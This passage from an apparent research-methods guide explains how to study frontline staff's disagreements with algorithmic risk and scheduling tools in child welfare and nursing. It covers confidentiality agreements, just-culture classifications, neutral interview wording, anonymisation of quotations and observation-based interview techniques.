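Management's view of the disagreement probably made such replies more likely. Kawakami and colleagues quote a deputy director of the county's human services department who said in 2018 that screeners focused on the immediate allegation rather than on risk a year or two later. Getting them to trust the score, she said, "is a process". Managers who saw the problem as a lack of trust would naturally respond to a complaint by explaining the score again. But many screeners had a different objection. Some thought a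 decision about a child's safety now shouldn't be based on a prediction about the next two years, and others accepted the longer view but didn't know how to combine it with their own.

Participants believed they had become less likely to disagree with the tool, and said they discussed its behaviour critically with colleagues less often. These are recollections, and nobody had measured either habit in earlier years. Some of the change was probably harmless, because people get used to a tool. But participants also said they had changed because they no longer expected their feedback to improve the tool.

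### Nobody with the authority to change the tool

The Allegheny staff felt they had little power to improve the model or change how their office used it. The allegation variables added in 2018 show that the county could respond to staff. But five of the nine screeners had used the tool since they started the job, so some may never have seen the county act on a request.

A comment box also works poorly for some of the screeners' objections. An analyst can correct a duplicate record in response to a single comment, but changing what the model predicts is a much larger decision. The designers deliberately chose a two-year outcome to complement the screeners' attention to immediate danger. A screener who objects to that choice needs to reach the people who set policy for the tool, because an analyst may only be able to explain the existing model.

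In hospitals, staff may lack the authority to change the score itself. National Nurses United's second survey, in early 2024, covered more than 2,300 nurses and union members, according to Firth in *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. Advisory Board (2024) reports that, among nurses in facilities where automated systems predict patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40 percent said they couldn't modify the scores to reflect their clinical judgment. There is a case for that restriction, because if anyone could edit a score, the hospital would lose its record of the model's prediction and could no longer check the model's accuracy. A nurse can work with a fixed score as long as she can record her disagreement and act on it.

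The most recent dispute concerns Timpani, a program that schedules nurses' shifts. HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company, developed it with the software firm Palantir and uses it in more than 130 hospitals. Unlike the other tools discussed here, Timpani forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead and doesn't score individual patients, but it raises the same question about who can correct a bad output.

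Wells and Park (2026) examine Timpani and two other technologies in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. The report opens with a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real nurses, who spends a week trying and failing to find someone who can override the scheduling system.

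A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change a published schedule. According to the newspaper El Financiero, he said that a team in Nashville controlled scheduling and that staff could contact it only through the Timpani app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it, and that nurses receive 98 percent of their shift preferences.

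As at UC Davis, the employer could be right about its policy and the nurse right about what happens on his ward. Local leaders may have the power to change a schedule but seldom use it, or staff may not know that leaders have it. The number of schedules that local leaders changed at each hospital would be much better evidence than either statement. The 98 percent figure doesn't help here because it measures how often nurses get the shifts they prefer, not what happens when a schedule is unsafe.

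HCA also objected to the evidence, saying that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the tool's impact. Wells and Park had held eight focus groups between April and June 2026 with 16 registered nurses in six states, followed by a September workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. HCA's objection is fair when applied to claims about how common these problems are, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't determine this or compare different kinds of hospital. It is weaker when applied to Luke's claim, which concerns one facility and which HCA could check. Wells defended the method by saying that independent research on these tools is scarce.

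The union's dispute with HCA continued in December 2026, when nurses protested in Tampa and demanded that the company end its contracts with Palantir. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports on a union survey of 256 Timpani users, which the union presented as evidence that the software made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir had previously called the union's claims baseless. The timing is a reason for caution about the union's figures, since 18 of the 20 HCA facilities it represents were beginning contract negotiations, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

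These nurses kept objecting, and one told WUSF that nurses gave "a lot of pushback" about staffing. Unionized staff can take complaints that go unresolved inside the hospital to contract talks and local radio, so an employer can't conclude from an empty feedback inbox that its staff are content.

### Psychological safety and the nursing units that recorded more errors

Psychological safety is a belief shared by members of a team that it is safe to take interpersonal risks with each other, such as asking a question that might sound ignorant, admitting a mistake, or telling a manager that a favoured tool is wrong. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, defined the term this way in 1999, after a puzzling result in her earlier research on hospitals.

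In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson compared eight nursing units in two hospitals. Units whose nurses rated their leadership more highly had higher rates of recorded drug errors, though she had expected well-led units to make fewer. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while those in others kept quiet for fear of blame. The more open units tended to have more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably recording more of their errors rather than making more.

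Eight units make a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. A unit with sicker patients or more complicated prescriptions might also have made more mistakes. But the study identifies a problem that affects any count of reports. If *N* is the number of errors and *p* is the share that staff report, the number of reports is

*R* = *Np*

A unit that makes 20 errors and reports 80 percent of them records 16. If another unit makes 50 errors but reports 10 percent of them, it records five and looks safer in the error reports.

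Psychological safety within a team does not ensure that staff report errors. Allegheny's screeners worked in an open room and would readily tell a colleague that a score of 19 made no sense, but some of them had stopped telling the people who ran the tool. A survey that asked only whether they felt comfortable speaking up with each other could have missed this. Fear is also only one obstacle to reporting. A just culture, which punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, might reassure a nurse in Beebe's position, but it would do little for a supervisor who feels safe enough to write a comment but expects nobody to read it.

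An agency that removes these obstacles should expect more reports, which may be a good sign. If reports triple in the month after managers start answering them, and nobody has changed the model or its data, staff have probably become more willing to report. A manager who treats the increase as a failure, or sets a target for reducing it, gives staff a new reason to stop reporting.

The agency can test this explanation by reviewing a random sample of cases each month, including cases that drew no complaint. If the share of wrong scores in the sample holds steady while reports increase, staff are probably reporting more of the errors they see. If both increase, the tool or its data has probably got worse.

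## Setting up a study that does not put staff at risk

An agency can use a monthly sample of cases to find out how many scores were wrong. But someone has to ask a supervisor why they followed a wrong score, and the supervisor may have to admit fault to answer honestly. The Virginia officer told Riley about changing defendants' answers, which a manager could have treated as misconduct. Staff can't take back what they said once a manager has read it, so researchers need to decide how to protect them before the first interview.

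American railroads have addressed a similar problem with their Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which lets train crews report unsafe events without fear of discipline. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) sets the rules for a 12-month trial at three terminals. The agreement is between the railroad Norfolk Southern, the unions SMART-TD and BLET, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety. It covers written reports rather than research interviews, but researchers setting up a study face most of the same decisions.

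### Decisions before the first interview

Staff will judge a study partly by who commissions it. An analytics team that presents override counts every month would be a poor choice to interview them, even if its members are fair. Kawakami and colleagues worked with Allegheny County as external researchers, and analyzed and wrote up their findings independently of the department. Outsiders still depend on the agency for access, so the contract should let the agency correct factual errors but not block publication.

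Someone with no say over the staff's careers should hold the recordings, notes and list of names. Train crews, for example, send their reports to NASA, the US space agency, which owns the information. NASA phones the employee if details are missing, removes anything that identifies people and passes on the rest. A university could do this for a hotline study.

Holding less data is safer still, but staff or researchers may later need the information that wasn't kept. NASA doesn't store the identity of the person who filed a report, so an employee who loses the receipt may be unable to prove that they filed one. Researchers who destroy the list linking names to transcripts can no longer delete an interview on request or compare it with the case file. They should finish that comparison first, then destroy the list by a date written into the agreement.

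Managers need to know in advance what they will receive. This could reasonably be themes and cleared quotations for the whole office, with no breakdown by team. On the railroad, a peer review team with equal numbers of management and union members reads the de-identified reports, alongside FRA staff. If NASA can't disguise the people in a report, the team never gets it. Researchers should follow the same rule, even when that means leaving out their best case, and should tell readers that they have withheld some accounts.

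The written agreement on discipline needs the most care. Norfolk Southern promises not to discipline employees over events that they report and NASA accepts, with some exceptions. It also promises not to use any report, accepted or not, to start or support discipline against the reporter or any other employee mentioned in it. A study should ask for a promise about the use of interviews and leave amnesty alone. No agency could sensibly agree to drop every matter that a worker mentions to a researcher, but it can agree to keep interviews out of disciplinary hearings. A clause might read:

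> The agency will not ask the researchers to reveal who took part or what anyone said. It will not use an interview, or any record of one, to begin or support action against the person interviewed or anyone they mention. This promise continues after the study ends.

The agency could still investigate an altered entry that it found in its own records, and the consent form should tell participants so.

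If staff have a union or other representative body, it should be a party to the agreement, because it can hold the agency to its promise when a single worker might not dare to. But unions also have positions to defend, as the nurses' dispute with HCA showed, so the union shouldn't hold the raw data or choose the participants.

Signatures alone don't create trust. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers an unnamed railroad's pilot with the same planned length, occupations and number of terminals. During its first nine months, employees remained wary of the promised confidentiality and protection from discipline. Members of the review teams suspected that the pilot's short length contributed, because the railroad had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. The evaluators spoke to those teams, safety managers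 and inspectors but did not survey the wider workforce, so the evidence of what crews thought is largely second-hand.

A manager should give the researchers a complete staff list and take no further part in recruitment. A manager who picks participants can favour people who like the tool, and will know whose words to look for in the findings. In a small office, the researchers can invite everyone, including the night shift, and have people reply to them directly. The railroad introduced its pilot over two days, between jobs, so it missed employees who were away.

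Colleagues may still see who takes part. In Allegheny, the researchers sat with screeners in an open workspace during working hours. An agency can make participation harder to spot by giving every worker the same half-hour away from the phones, whether or not they talk to a researcher.

The last decision is how to report the results to staff. They should see the findings no later than managers do, and managers should commit to a written reply by a fixed date. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that trust grows as employees see that colleagues who report are not punished and that reports lead to improvements. The findings also need to reach someone who can act on them at every site. One review team replaced some outdated terminology at its own terminal but did not propose the change for other terminals, though it agreed that they probably had the same problem.

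### Just culture and three kinds of conduct

What an agency can promise depends on how it normally treats mistakes. Under a just culture, it punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents, argued in the 1990s that people will report problems only if they trust the organisation and know where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned the idea into a scheme for hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) he describes three classes of conduct:

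- Human error is unintended, such as drifting over the speed limit without noticing. The organisation should look for what made the slip likely.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that someone has come to think is acceptable, such as skipping a second identity check on a familiar patient. It calls for coaching and for changes to whatever encourages the shortcut.
- Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. Marx thinks punishment is appropriate here.

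Marx wants managers to judge the choice rather than its result, so a reckless act deserves the same response whether or not anyone was hurt.

An override made in good faith usually falls outside all three classes. Suppose a supervisor screens out a family with a score of 19 because an investigator visited last week and found the children safe. The rules allow this, and she records her reason. If a child is injured a month later, her decision is still not misconduct. If she misread the date and the visit was last year, she made a human error, and the agency should ask why the date was easy to misread on the screen.

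A workaround that breaks a rule is harder to judge. The nurses who delayed escalating a patient's care without telling colleagues meant to wait, so this isn't human error. If waiting has become normal on a nurse's ward and she sees little danger in it, Marx's scheme would class it as at-risk behaviour. But Marx accepts that some knowing violations are right, because rules don't fit every circumstance. The manager has to find out what the nurse knew about the patient and why she didn't record the delay.

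The Wisconsin caseworkers who exaggerated children's needs were falsifying records, even if they often meant to help the child. Under Marx's definitions, a caseworker who saw no danger in the false entry engaged in at-risk behaviour, while one who made it knowing that it could send a child to the wrong placement was reckless. Many employers would treat both as dishonesty without considering risk.

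Altered entries are a hard case for a study agreement. NASA rejects reports of wilful rule violations and criminal offences, and the staff who file them get no amnesty, though the railroad still can't use the reports as evidence. Researchers who offered no protection for altered entries would probably hear about very few. Without a promise of protection, the agency would not have heard a staff member's account of falsifying a child's record, and it can still find the entry for itself. This justifies the promise even though it seems wrong to let someone describe doing this and face no consequences. The promise needs an exception for cases where a child is in danger now, because the argument fails there.

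Agencies can also mean different things by "just culture". According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), Marx listed four kinds of conduct in 2001, one of which was "knowing violations", and five in 2019. An agency should write its definitions into the agreement.

Someone then has to decide which class an act belongs to. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. Marx's observations support this concern. He found that hospital staff held doctors and nurses to very different standards for the same failure to clean their hands. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* adds that leaders can often recite the correct definitions while their human-resources procedures set up an unjust disciplinary process. Before signing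 an agreement, researchers should read the disciplinary policy and ask who classifies acts under it. They should not classify participants' conduct themselves.

### What researchers cannot promise

Researchers can't promise confidentiality when a child or patient is in danger. Many places legally require social workers and nurses to report suspected child abuse, and the duty sometimes extends to researchers. The rules vary, so the team needs local legal advice before it writes the consent form. It can reduce the chance of having to break confidentiality by asking about closed cases and asking participants to leave out families' names. Staff must also keep using the normal channels for urgent problems. Under the rail agreement, crews must still report unsafe conditions by the fastest means possible.

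Researchers also cannot promise that their files will be safe from courts or public-records laws. In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information act forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its safety reports. Christensen (2007) writes in *Learning from Incidents* that airlines and other operators criticized the authority, and that half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996. Other things may have changed in those two years, but the timing suggests that disclosure caused much of the drop.

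In 2001, Denmark's parliament made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports of flight-safety events and barred prosecution based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports then rose by more than 75 percent. Because the new law also made it illegal not to report, the increase can't show how much confidentiality contributed. Dekker and Laursen say that reporting systems that moved to confidentiality all saw a huge increase in reports, though their examples also come partly from Denmark.

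Research teams are rarely protected by a law like Denmark's, so their best protection is to keep few records that a court could demand. Group interviews add a risk that the researchers don't control. *Nursing Students’ Perceptions of Lecturers’ Caring Presence During Online Learning* acknowledges that it could not guarantee anonymity in its focus groups because the participants knew one another. Individual interviews are safer when staff may admit to altering scores or skipping steps.

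The interviewer can explain the limits of confidentiality by saying, "I won't tell anyone at the agency what you say unless I learn that a child is in danger now or the law requires me to hand over my notes."

### Questions that do not assign blame

Participants can hear blame in a question even when it is mildly worded. "Why did you not follow the tool?" implies that following it was the normal thing to do, so the participant starts by defending the decision. The neutral questions below ask for the same information without that assumption.

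| Blaming question | Neutral question |
|---|---|
| Why did you not follow the tool? | Tell me about a case where you and the score differed. |
| Do you ever change answers to get the score you want? | When an answer on the form could go either way, how do you settle it? |
| Why didn't you report the error? | Once you had noticed that, what happened next? |
| Didn't you check the family's history? | What had you looked at by the time you saw the score? |
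| Why was your override reason so short? | Who did you expect to read what you wrote? |

In the Federal Railroad Administration's 2014 interview form, *Railroad Employees Views of C3RS*, the interviewer explains that nobody will record names, only a general description such as "labor or management", and asks what employees thought of their experience with the reporting system. The interviewer also asks whether they would bet five dollars that the programme will still be running in five years, and why. In answering, an employee can express serious doubts about management without accusing anyone.

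The evidence that forgiving wording produces more honest answers is modest. In *Minimizing social desirability bias in measuring sensitive topics*, Charles and Dattalo gave 220 mental-health providers 15 pairs of survey items on stigma towards service users. On average, the providers agreed more with the items in forgiving language. The wish to look good significantly influenced their answers to the traditionally worded items, but not to the forgiving ones. This is encouraging because the participants were professionals describing attitudes that reflect badly on them. But higher agreement doesn't prove greater honesty, since a forgiving statement may also be easier to agree with.

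In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent evidence of whether 79 of them had cheated. Among those who had, 25 percent admitted it when promised confidentiality, and 74 percent did when the questionnaire was anonymous. Telling students that a behaviour was common made no difference, so an interviewer who says "lots of people adjust the answers" may gain nothing and may suggest the idea to the participant.

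The gap between 25 and 74 percent matters because an interview can be confidential but never anonymous to the interviewer. If 40 of 100 caseworkers had altered an entry and they admitted it at the same rates as the students, 10 would admit it in interviews and about 30 in an anonymous survey. Students who cheated are only a rough guide to caseworkers, so the gap could be quite different. Still, a low number of admissions in interviews is weak evidence that few people alter entries, and a short anonymous questionnaire would be an easy check to add.

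Other research finds smaller effects. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) cites an experiment in which 33 percent of people who had received an unsatisfactory grade denied it in a telephone interview, compared with 20 percent online. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that stronger promises of confidentiality improved responses only slightly, and only for sensitive questions. The promise may do little unless people believe it, which is one more reason to get the agreement signed first. None of this research tested how staff report mistakes made with a decision-support tool.

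### Asking for cases where the score was right

If a study's invitation says "Tell us about problems with the screening tool", people with a grievance will volunteer first, and everyone else will search their memory for failures. "What does the algorithm get wrong?" is a loaded question because it assumes the software is at fault, just as "Why did you not follow the tool?" assumes the worker is.

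Interviewers can correct this by asking every participant for both kinds of case, with equal time and follow-up. After a case in which the score seemed wrong, the interviewer can say, "Now tell me about a time when you disagreed with the score and later thought it had been right." The interviewer should also ask for cases in which the worker and the score agreed and both turned out to be wrong. Staff are unlikely to raise these unprompted, since nobody in the Douglas County recordings questioned a score that matched the team's view. Changing the order of the requests between interviews keeps the same kind of case from always coming first, when participants are freshest.

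Some participants won't have an example of every kind, and the interviewer shouldn't press them to invent one. A screener may never learn what happened to a family after a screen-out, so "I never found out" is a useful answer.

Asking each person for one case in which the score was right and one in which it was wrong can't show how often the tool fails. If 13 people answer both questions, the study will have 13 cases of each kind, whatever the tool's error rate.

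NASA rejects reports that consist only of personal grievances, such as unfair treatment by a supervisor. Researchers would do better to keep such complaints and mark them separately from accounts of the tool's output. A Wisconsin caseworker's complaint about foster payments, for example, could have led researchers to the altered scores.

### Four supervisors and one quotation

Removing names doesn't protect people in a small office. Imagine a hotline with four supervisors. Three have held the post for more than five years, two on days and one on nights. The fourth works days and started last year. The rail agreement calls for withholding details if fewer than three easily identifiable people could have made a report, and the table shows whether several descriptions meet that limit.

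| Description printed with a quotation | Supervisors who fit | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor | Four | Keep |
| A supervisor with more than five years in the post | Three | Leave out tenure |
| A day supervisor with more than five years in the post | Two | Leave out shift and tenure |
| A night supervisor | One | Leave out shift |
| A supervisor who says "when I started last year" | One | Cut those words |
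| A supervisor who overrode a 19 in a truancy case in March | One, for anyone who can search the case system | Print "a high score" and drop the month |

The description with three matches does not actually pass, because an experienced supervisor who reads it can rule herself out, leaving two. Only "supervisor" on its own still leaves three candidates for a reader on the team.

Codes such as "Supervisor 2" can also expose staff, because they link a person's quotations. If one quotation mentions night work and another under the same code criticises the director, colleagues who know which supervisor works nights can tell who made the criticism. *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, an interview study in the small research community of Flanders, notes that identifying the speaker of one quotation could expose all of that person's quotations.

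Kawakami and colleagues left codes off some sensitive quotations and published participants' backgrounds only as totals. But some of those totals describe a single person, such as the one supervisor who had never done the job without the tool. The paper also gives the codes of the two supervisors whom the researchers interviewed but did not observe, so a colleague who remembered which supervisors the researchers had sat with could narrow any coded quotation to two people. *Expatriate Nurses’ Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation* was stricter. It never attached a combination of code, nationality, hospital, speciality and tenure to a quotation, and if a nurse's own words named a country, it gave no other identifying detail about that nurse.

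Totals can expose people even without quotations. A manager who reads that "all four supervisors had followed scores they doubted" knows what each of them admitted. The researchers could combine the supervisors with the screeners and write "some staff", but readers then couldn't tell whether a finding was about the people who recommend a decision or those who make it. The researchers should combine the groups only for sensitive findings in which the role doesn't matter.

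*Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* warns that colleagues may also recognise a speaker by a turn of phrase that means nothing to an outsider. The sources in that review suggest removing identifying details, replacing them with broader categories or fictionalising them. Another option, used in *Navigating Confidentiality Dilemmas in Student Support*, is to merge several people's experiences into a composite account.

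Disguising a case with invented details is risky in research on tool failures, because small facts can determine what the software did. Under Allegheny's 2024 rules, for example, the high-risk default would no longer apply if an only child's age were changed from 15 to 16. Writing "a teenager" is safer than giving a false age, provided the researchers check the exact age first. They should also show each participant the quotations they plan to print, because the participant knows best what colleagues would recognise.

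## Observing the work and interviewing about particular cases

When a screener describes a particular referral, with its date and score, researchers can compare her account with the file. A general opinion, such as that the tool "gets big families wrong", is too vague to check. Researchers can collect accounts of particular cases by watching staff make decisions or by asking about past ones.

### Watching staff decide

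Contextual inquiry means watching people do their real work and asking about it as they go. *Protocol for a qualitative study to explore acceptability, barriers and facilitators*, a plan for studying technology that connects optometrists with hospital eye clinics, explains that people immersed in everyday tasks know their own habits only tacitly. For example, a screener interviewed in a meeting room may recite the procedure from her training without thinking to mention a step she takes at her desk, such as running the score a second time without one relative.

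The researcher sits where they can see the screener's screen, notes the time of each step and stays quiet during calls. In a pause, the researcher asks about something the screener has just done, for example, "You closed the score and went back to the father's record. What were you looking for?" The researcher then offers an interpretation and lets the screener correct it. The notes should separate what the screener did and said from the researcher's interpretation.

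People can also think aloud, narrating their thoughts as they work. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers asked judges to do this while completing a survey about the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool. They also invited the judges to say whether they would present the information differently. That question helps when testing a survey, but on real cases it should wait until the end, because someone looking for improvements to a screen is no longer using it normally.

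A call screener can't talk to a researcher while listening to a caller. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) describes a similar problem with people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. They could listen so intently that they forgot to say what they were doing. The interviewers gave short prompts, such as "What are you trying to do on this screen?", and asked about difficult steps afterwards. On a hotline or a ward, the researcher will have to hold most questions until the call or treatment ends, and should then ask them within minutes.

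Observation catches small steps that people leave out of interviews, but it is a slow way to find rare failures. The AFST researchers watched supervisors make 14 decisions. If one score in 50 is obviously wrong, someone who watches that many decisions has only about a 25 percent chance of seeing such a score.

Watching staff before a tool arrives is also useful, because nobody can later recover how they decided without it. *Sibyl* (2021) reports such observations from a Colorado county where teams screen most child-welfare referrals. Screening took five to ten minutes, and the teams spent much of that time weighing factors that made abuse more or less likely. Later observers could use notes like these to see whether a score had shortened or replaced that discussion.

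Where teams deliberate aloud, as in Douglas County, a recording can replace the observer. It preserves the order of events, including whether anyone had reached a view before the score appeared, and several researchers can check each other's interpretations of it. It won't capture what a junior caseworker thought but didn't say, and it is little use when a supervisor decides alone. Playing a few minutes back to participants soon afterwards can recover some of what they left unsaid.

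### Choosing cases from the log

Interviewees who choose their own examples tend to pick dramatic ones. Researchers can avoid relying on memory by drawing cases from the tool's log, which usually records the score, the decision and when each was made.

| Cases to sample | How to find them | What to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The decision differs from the default | Whether the person doubted the score or had another reason |
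| Agreements | The decision matches the default | Whether the score looked right, and whether anyone checked |
| Changed minds | Someone edited the recommendation after opening the score, or the supervisor departed from it | What the person thought before seeing the score |
| No score | The score field is blank or shows an error, or the decision came first | Whether the software failed, records were missing or staff skipped the tool |

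Within each group, researchers should pick cases at random from the complete log. Managers should have no part in the choice, as with recruitment. Some logs keep only the final version of a recommendation, so researchers using them have to ask staff whether they changed their minds.

Sampling equal numbers of agreements and overrides makes the rarer group easier to study but distorts any overall count. Suppose a month's log holds 300 agreements and 60 overrides, and researchers discuss ten of each with staff. Staff doubt the score in one of the ten agreements and four of the ten overrides, or 25 percent of the 20 cases. Applied to the whole log, the same rates would give 30 doubtful scores among the agreements and 24 among the overrides, or 15 percent of the 360 cases. Ten cases per group are too few to trust either percentage. But agreements are still worth discussing in interviews, because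 more than half of the doubtful scores could be in files where staff followed the tool.

The cases should also be recent. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, usually looked for incidents from the previous three months, though people remembered some clearly after a year or more. These were vivid events, sometimes with lives at stake, which people had gone over many times since. A screener will forget an ordinary referral much sooner, so two weeks is a sensible limit for routine agreements. If she remembers nothing about a case, the interviewer should note that and move to the next one. Otherwise she will probably read the file and work out what she must have thought.

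### Critical incidents

The psychologist John Flanagan developed the critical incident technique during the Second World War and set it out in *The critical incident technique* (1954). He asked combat pilots, for example, to think of a time when they had felt disoriented in the air and to describe what they had seen, heard or felt. An incident is an event that the person observed directly, and it is critical if it significantly affected the outcome.

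In *The Critical Incident Technique*, Woolsey (1986) explains Flanagan's method in five steps. Researchers state the aim of the activity, decide who will report and which events count, collect the incidents, group them by content, and write up the results. The aim needs to be simple because participants use it to choose which incidents to report. On a hotline, the aim might be "deciding whether a family needs a visit", and a critical incident would be a time when the algorithm's score made that decision noticeably easier or harder.

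Wording that seems harmless can put people off, so researchers should test it first. In a study of friendship, Woolsey originally asked about "your best friend", which irritated some men who didn't have a single best friend, so she changed it to "close friend". A screener who is asked for "the worst score you've seen" might similarly get stuck trying to rank cases.

For *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), researchers asked instructors about their most memorable attempts to shape how students used AI, and made it clear that failures counted. They kept the conversation concrete by discussing real course materials, and they didn't name any AI tool until the instructor did. Someone interviewing hotline staff can similarly open with "Tell me about a recent referral that was hard to decide", waiting to see whether the worker mentions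 the score.

The technique collects many incidents quickly, but it misses whatever staff don't find memorable, such as a gradual rise in scores. Flanagan took full and precise details as a sign that a report was accurate, and vagueness as a sign that some of it might be wrong. Vagueness is a useful warning, but people can also describe a mistaken memory in detail, so a precise account still needs checking.

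### Going over one decision several times

The critical decision method builds on Flanagan's technique but spends most of the interview on one incident. Klein and his colleagues developed it by interviewing fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, later used it with ten specialists, who each described a difficult case. The interviewer goes over the incident in four passes:

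1. **Choose the incident.** The participant tells the story from beginning to end. Klein and MacGregor found that hearing all of it before asking for details made the interviewer a listener rather than an interrogator, and that people cooperated more.
2. **Build a timeline.** Together they put the events in order, with how long each took and what the person knew at the time. This exposes gaps and contradictions. In *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations*, participants drew the line themselves.
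3. **Probe the decision points.** A decision point is any moment when someone could have acted differently, even if the person considered no alternative. The interviewer asks what the person noticed, expected and wished they had known, and where a less experienced colleague might have gone wrong.
4. **Ask "what if".** Islam and colleagues asked how a doctor would have responded to a different pathogen. On a hotline, the interviewer could ask what would have happened if the score had been 8 instead of 17.

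The third pass needs care because experienced people often don't compare options. Klein and MacGregor argue that experienced people under time pressure recognise a situation as typical and take the first course of action that seems workable. For example, a fire commander who sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor calls for more crews without weighing alternatives. If an interviewer asks a screener which options she weighed, she may invent some. "What did you notice?" is a better question, but the answer will still be incomplete. Klein and MacGregor found that people had trouble naming the cues behind fast decisions.

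Detailed interviews can explain decisions that would look like inaction in a log. The specialists Islam and colleagues interviewed often watched and waited instead of prescribing antibiotics, and one said that not prescribing can look like doing nothing.

Interviewing staff about particular cases takes time. *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system* describes earlier work in which researchers held two-hour interviews with emergency doctors and heart specialists. Few agencies can release many staff for that long, so researchers should save the full method for cases in which the order of events matters.

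### A one-hour interview guide

This guide shortens the four passes to leave time for a second case. The interviewer should draw both cases from the log beforehand and choose two of different kinds, such as an override and an agreement.

| Minutes | What to say | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | "I want to understand how you make these decisions. I'm not checking your work." Explain the limits of confidentiality and ask for consent. | Consent, and the person's role in general terms |
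| 5–10 | "Tell me about a recent referral that was hard to decide." | Whether the score comes up unprompted |
| 10–18 | "You handled this one on [date]. What do you remember before we open it?" Then open the file as it stood when they decided. "Take me through it from the start." | The story in the person's own order, without interruption |
| 18–26 | "What happened first? What did you think before you saw the score? What number did you expect?" | A timeline, with the source of each time |
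| 26–38 | "What did you notice at that point? What information was missing? Could anyone have handled it differently?" | Facts that someone could look up, kept apart from opinions |
| 38–42 | "If the score had been much lower, what would you have done next?" | The answer, marked as a guess |
| 42–54 | "Now let's look at a different kind of case." Repeat the main questions. | The same details, in less depth |
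| 54–60 | "Did you tell anyone about either score? What happened then? What should I have asked?" | Who heard about it, and any reply |

### From "it's always too high" to one referral

The following exchange is invented.

If a screener says that the score is "always too high", the interviewer asks when that last happened and doesn't dispute the word "always".

"Last week, I think," she says. "A dad with a little boy." She remembers that a neighbour reported the boy was outside alone after dark. They find the referral in the log, with a score of 17.

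"What number were you expecting?" the interviewer asks.

"Eight, maybe nine. Dad's got no history, and it's just the two of them."

The interviewer asks who was on the referral when she ran the score. She looks and finds the boy's uncle. "He moved out in January. The neighbour told me. But he's still listed at that address, and he's got a long record."

"What did you do when you saw the 17?"

"I recommended screening it out, and I told my supervisor about the uncle. She screened it in." Nobody had recalculated the score without the uncle.

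The interviewer can now write an account that someone else could check:

> On Tuesday 3 March 2026 at 2.10 pm, a referral about a boy left outside alone scored 17. The screener expected 8 or 9. The referral included an uncle who, according to the caller, had left the household in January. The screener recommended screening it out and told the supervisor about the uncle. The supervisor screened it in, and nobody reran the score without the uncle.

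An analyst can check the time, the score and the people on the referral against the log, and can recalculate the score without the uncle. It is harder to confirm that he moved, and he may still look after the boy every day. One case can't show that scores are "always" too high, so the interviewer should next ask about the most recent score that looked too low.

### How accounts go wrong

Once people know how a case ended, the ending tends to seem more predictable than it was. A nurse whose patient later developed sepsis may sincerely remember doubting the tool's low risk score even if she didn't. The interviewer should therefore open the file only as it stood at the time of the decision and ask what the nurse thought before discussing what happened next. Recording when she learned the outcome also helps. Very recent cases have the further advantage that often nobody knows the outcome yet.

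People also tidy their stories, leaving out false starts and giving reasons that came to them later. Comparing their account with the times in the log can reveal this, but the interviewer should raise any mismatch as something to work out together: "The log has the score at 2.10 and your note at 2.25. Does that fit how you remember it?" The screener's account may still be right, since she could have decided during the call and typed her note afterwards.

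Showing participants the finished account is a limited check on its accuracy. Klein and MacGregor say that people were pleased with the accuracy of their reports almost every time, which suggests that the interviewers had understood them. But participants who tidied the story when they told it would also recognise the tidied version as their own.

Staff who are being watched may follow the procedure more closely than usual, or override the tool more often to show their independence. The researcher can treat the first day as practice, then use the log to compare the same people's decisions in weeks with and without an observer. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the observations, but a small one would not be very reassuring, because an observer sees few decisions.

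Interviewers can also spoil an account by defending the tool. If an interviewer corrects a screener's mistaken belief about the model, the screener learns that her answers can be wrong and will probably offer fewer of them. It is better to ask "What have you seen that makes you think so?" and explain the model after the interview. Agreeing warmly with every complaint can distort the account just as much. A colleague who reads the first two transcripts can mark each place where the interviewer explained, praised or criticised the tool.

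### Vignettes, mock-ups and focus groups

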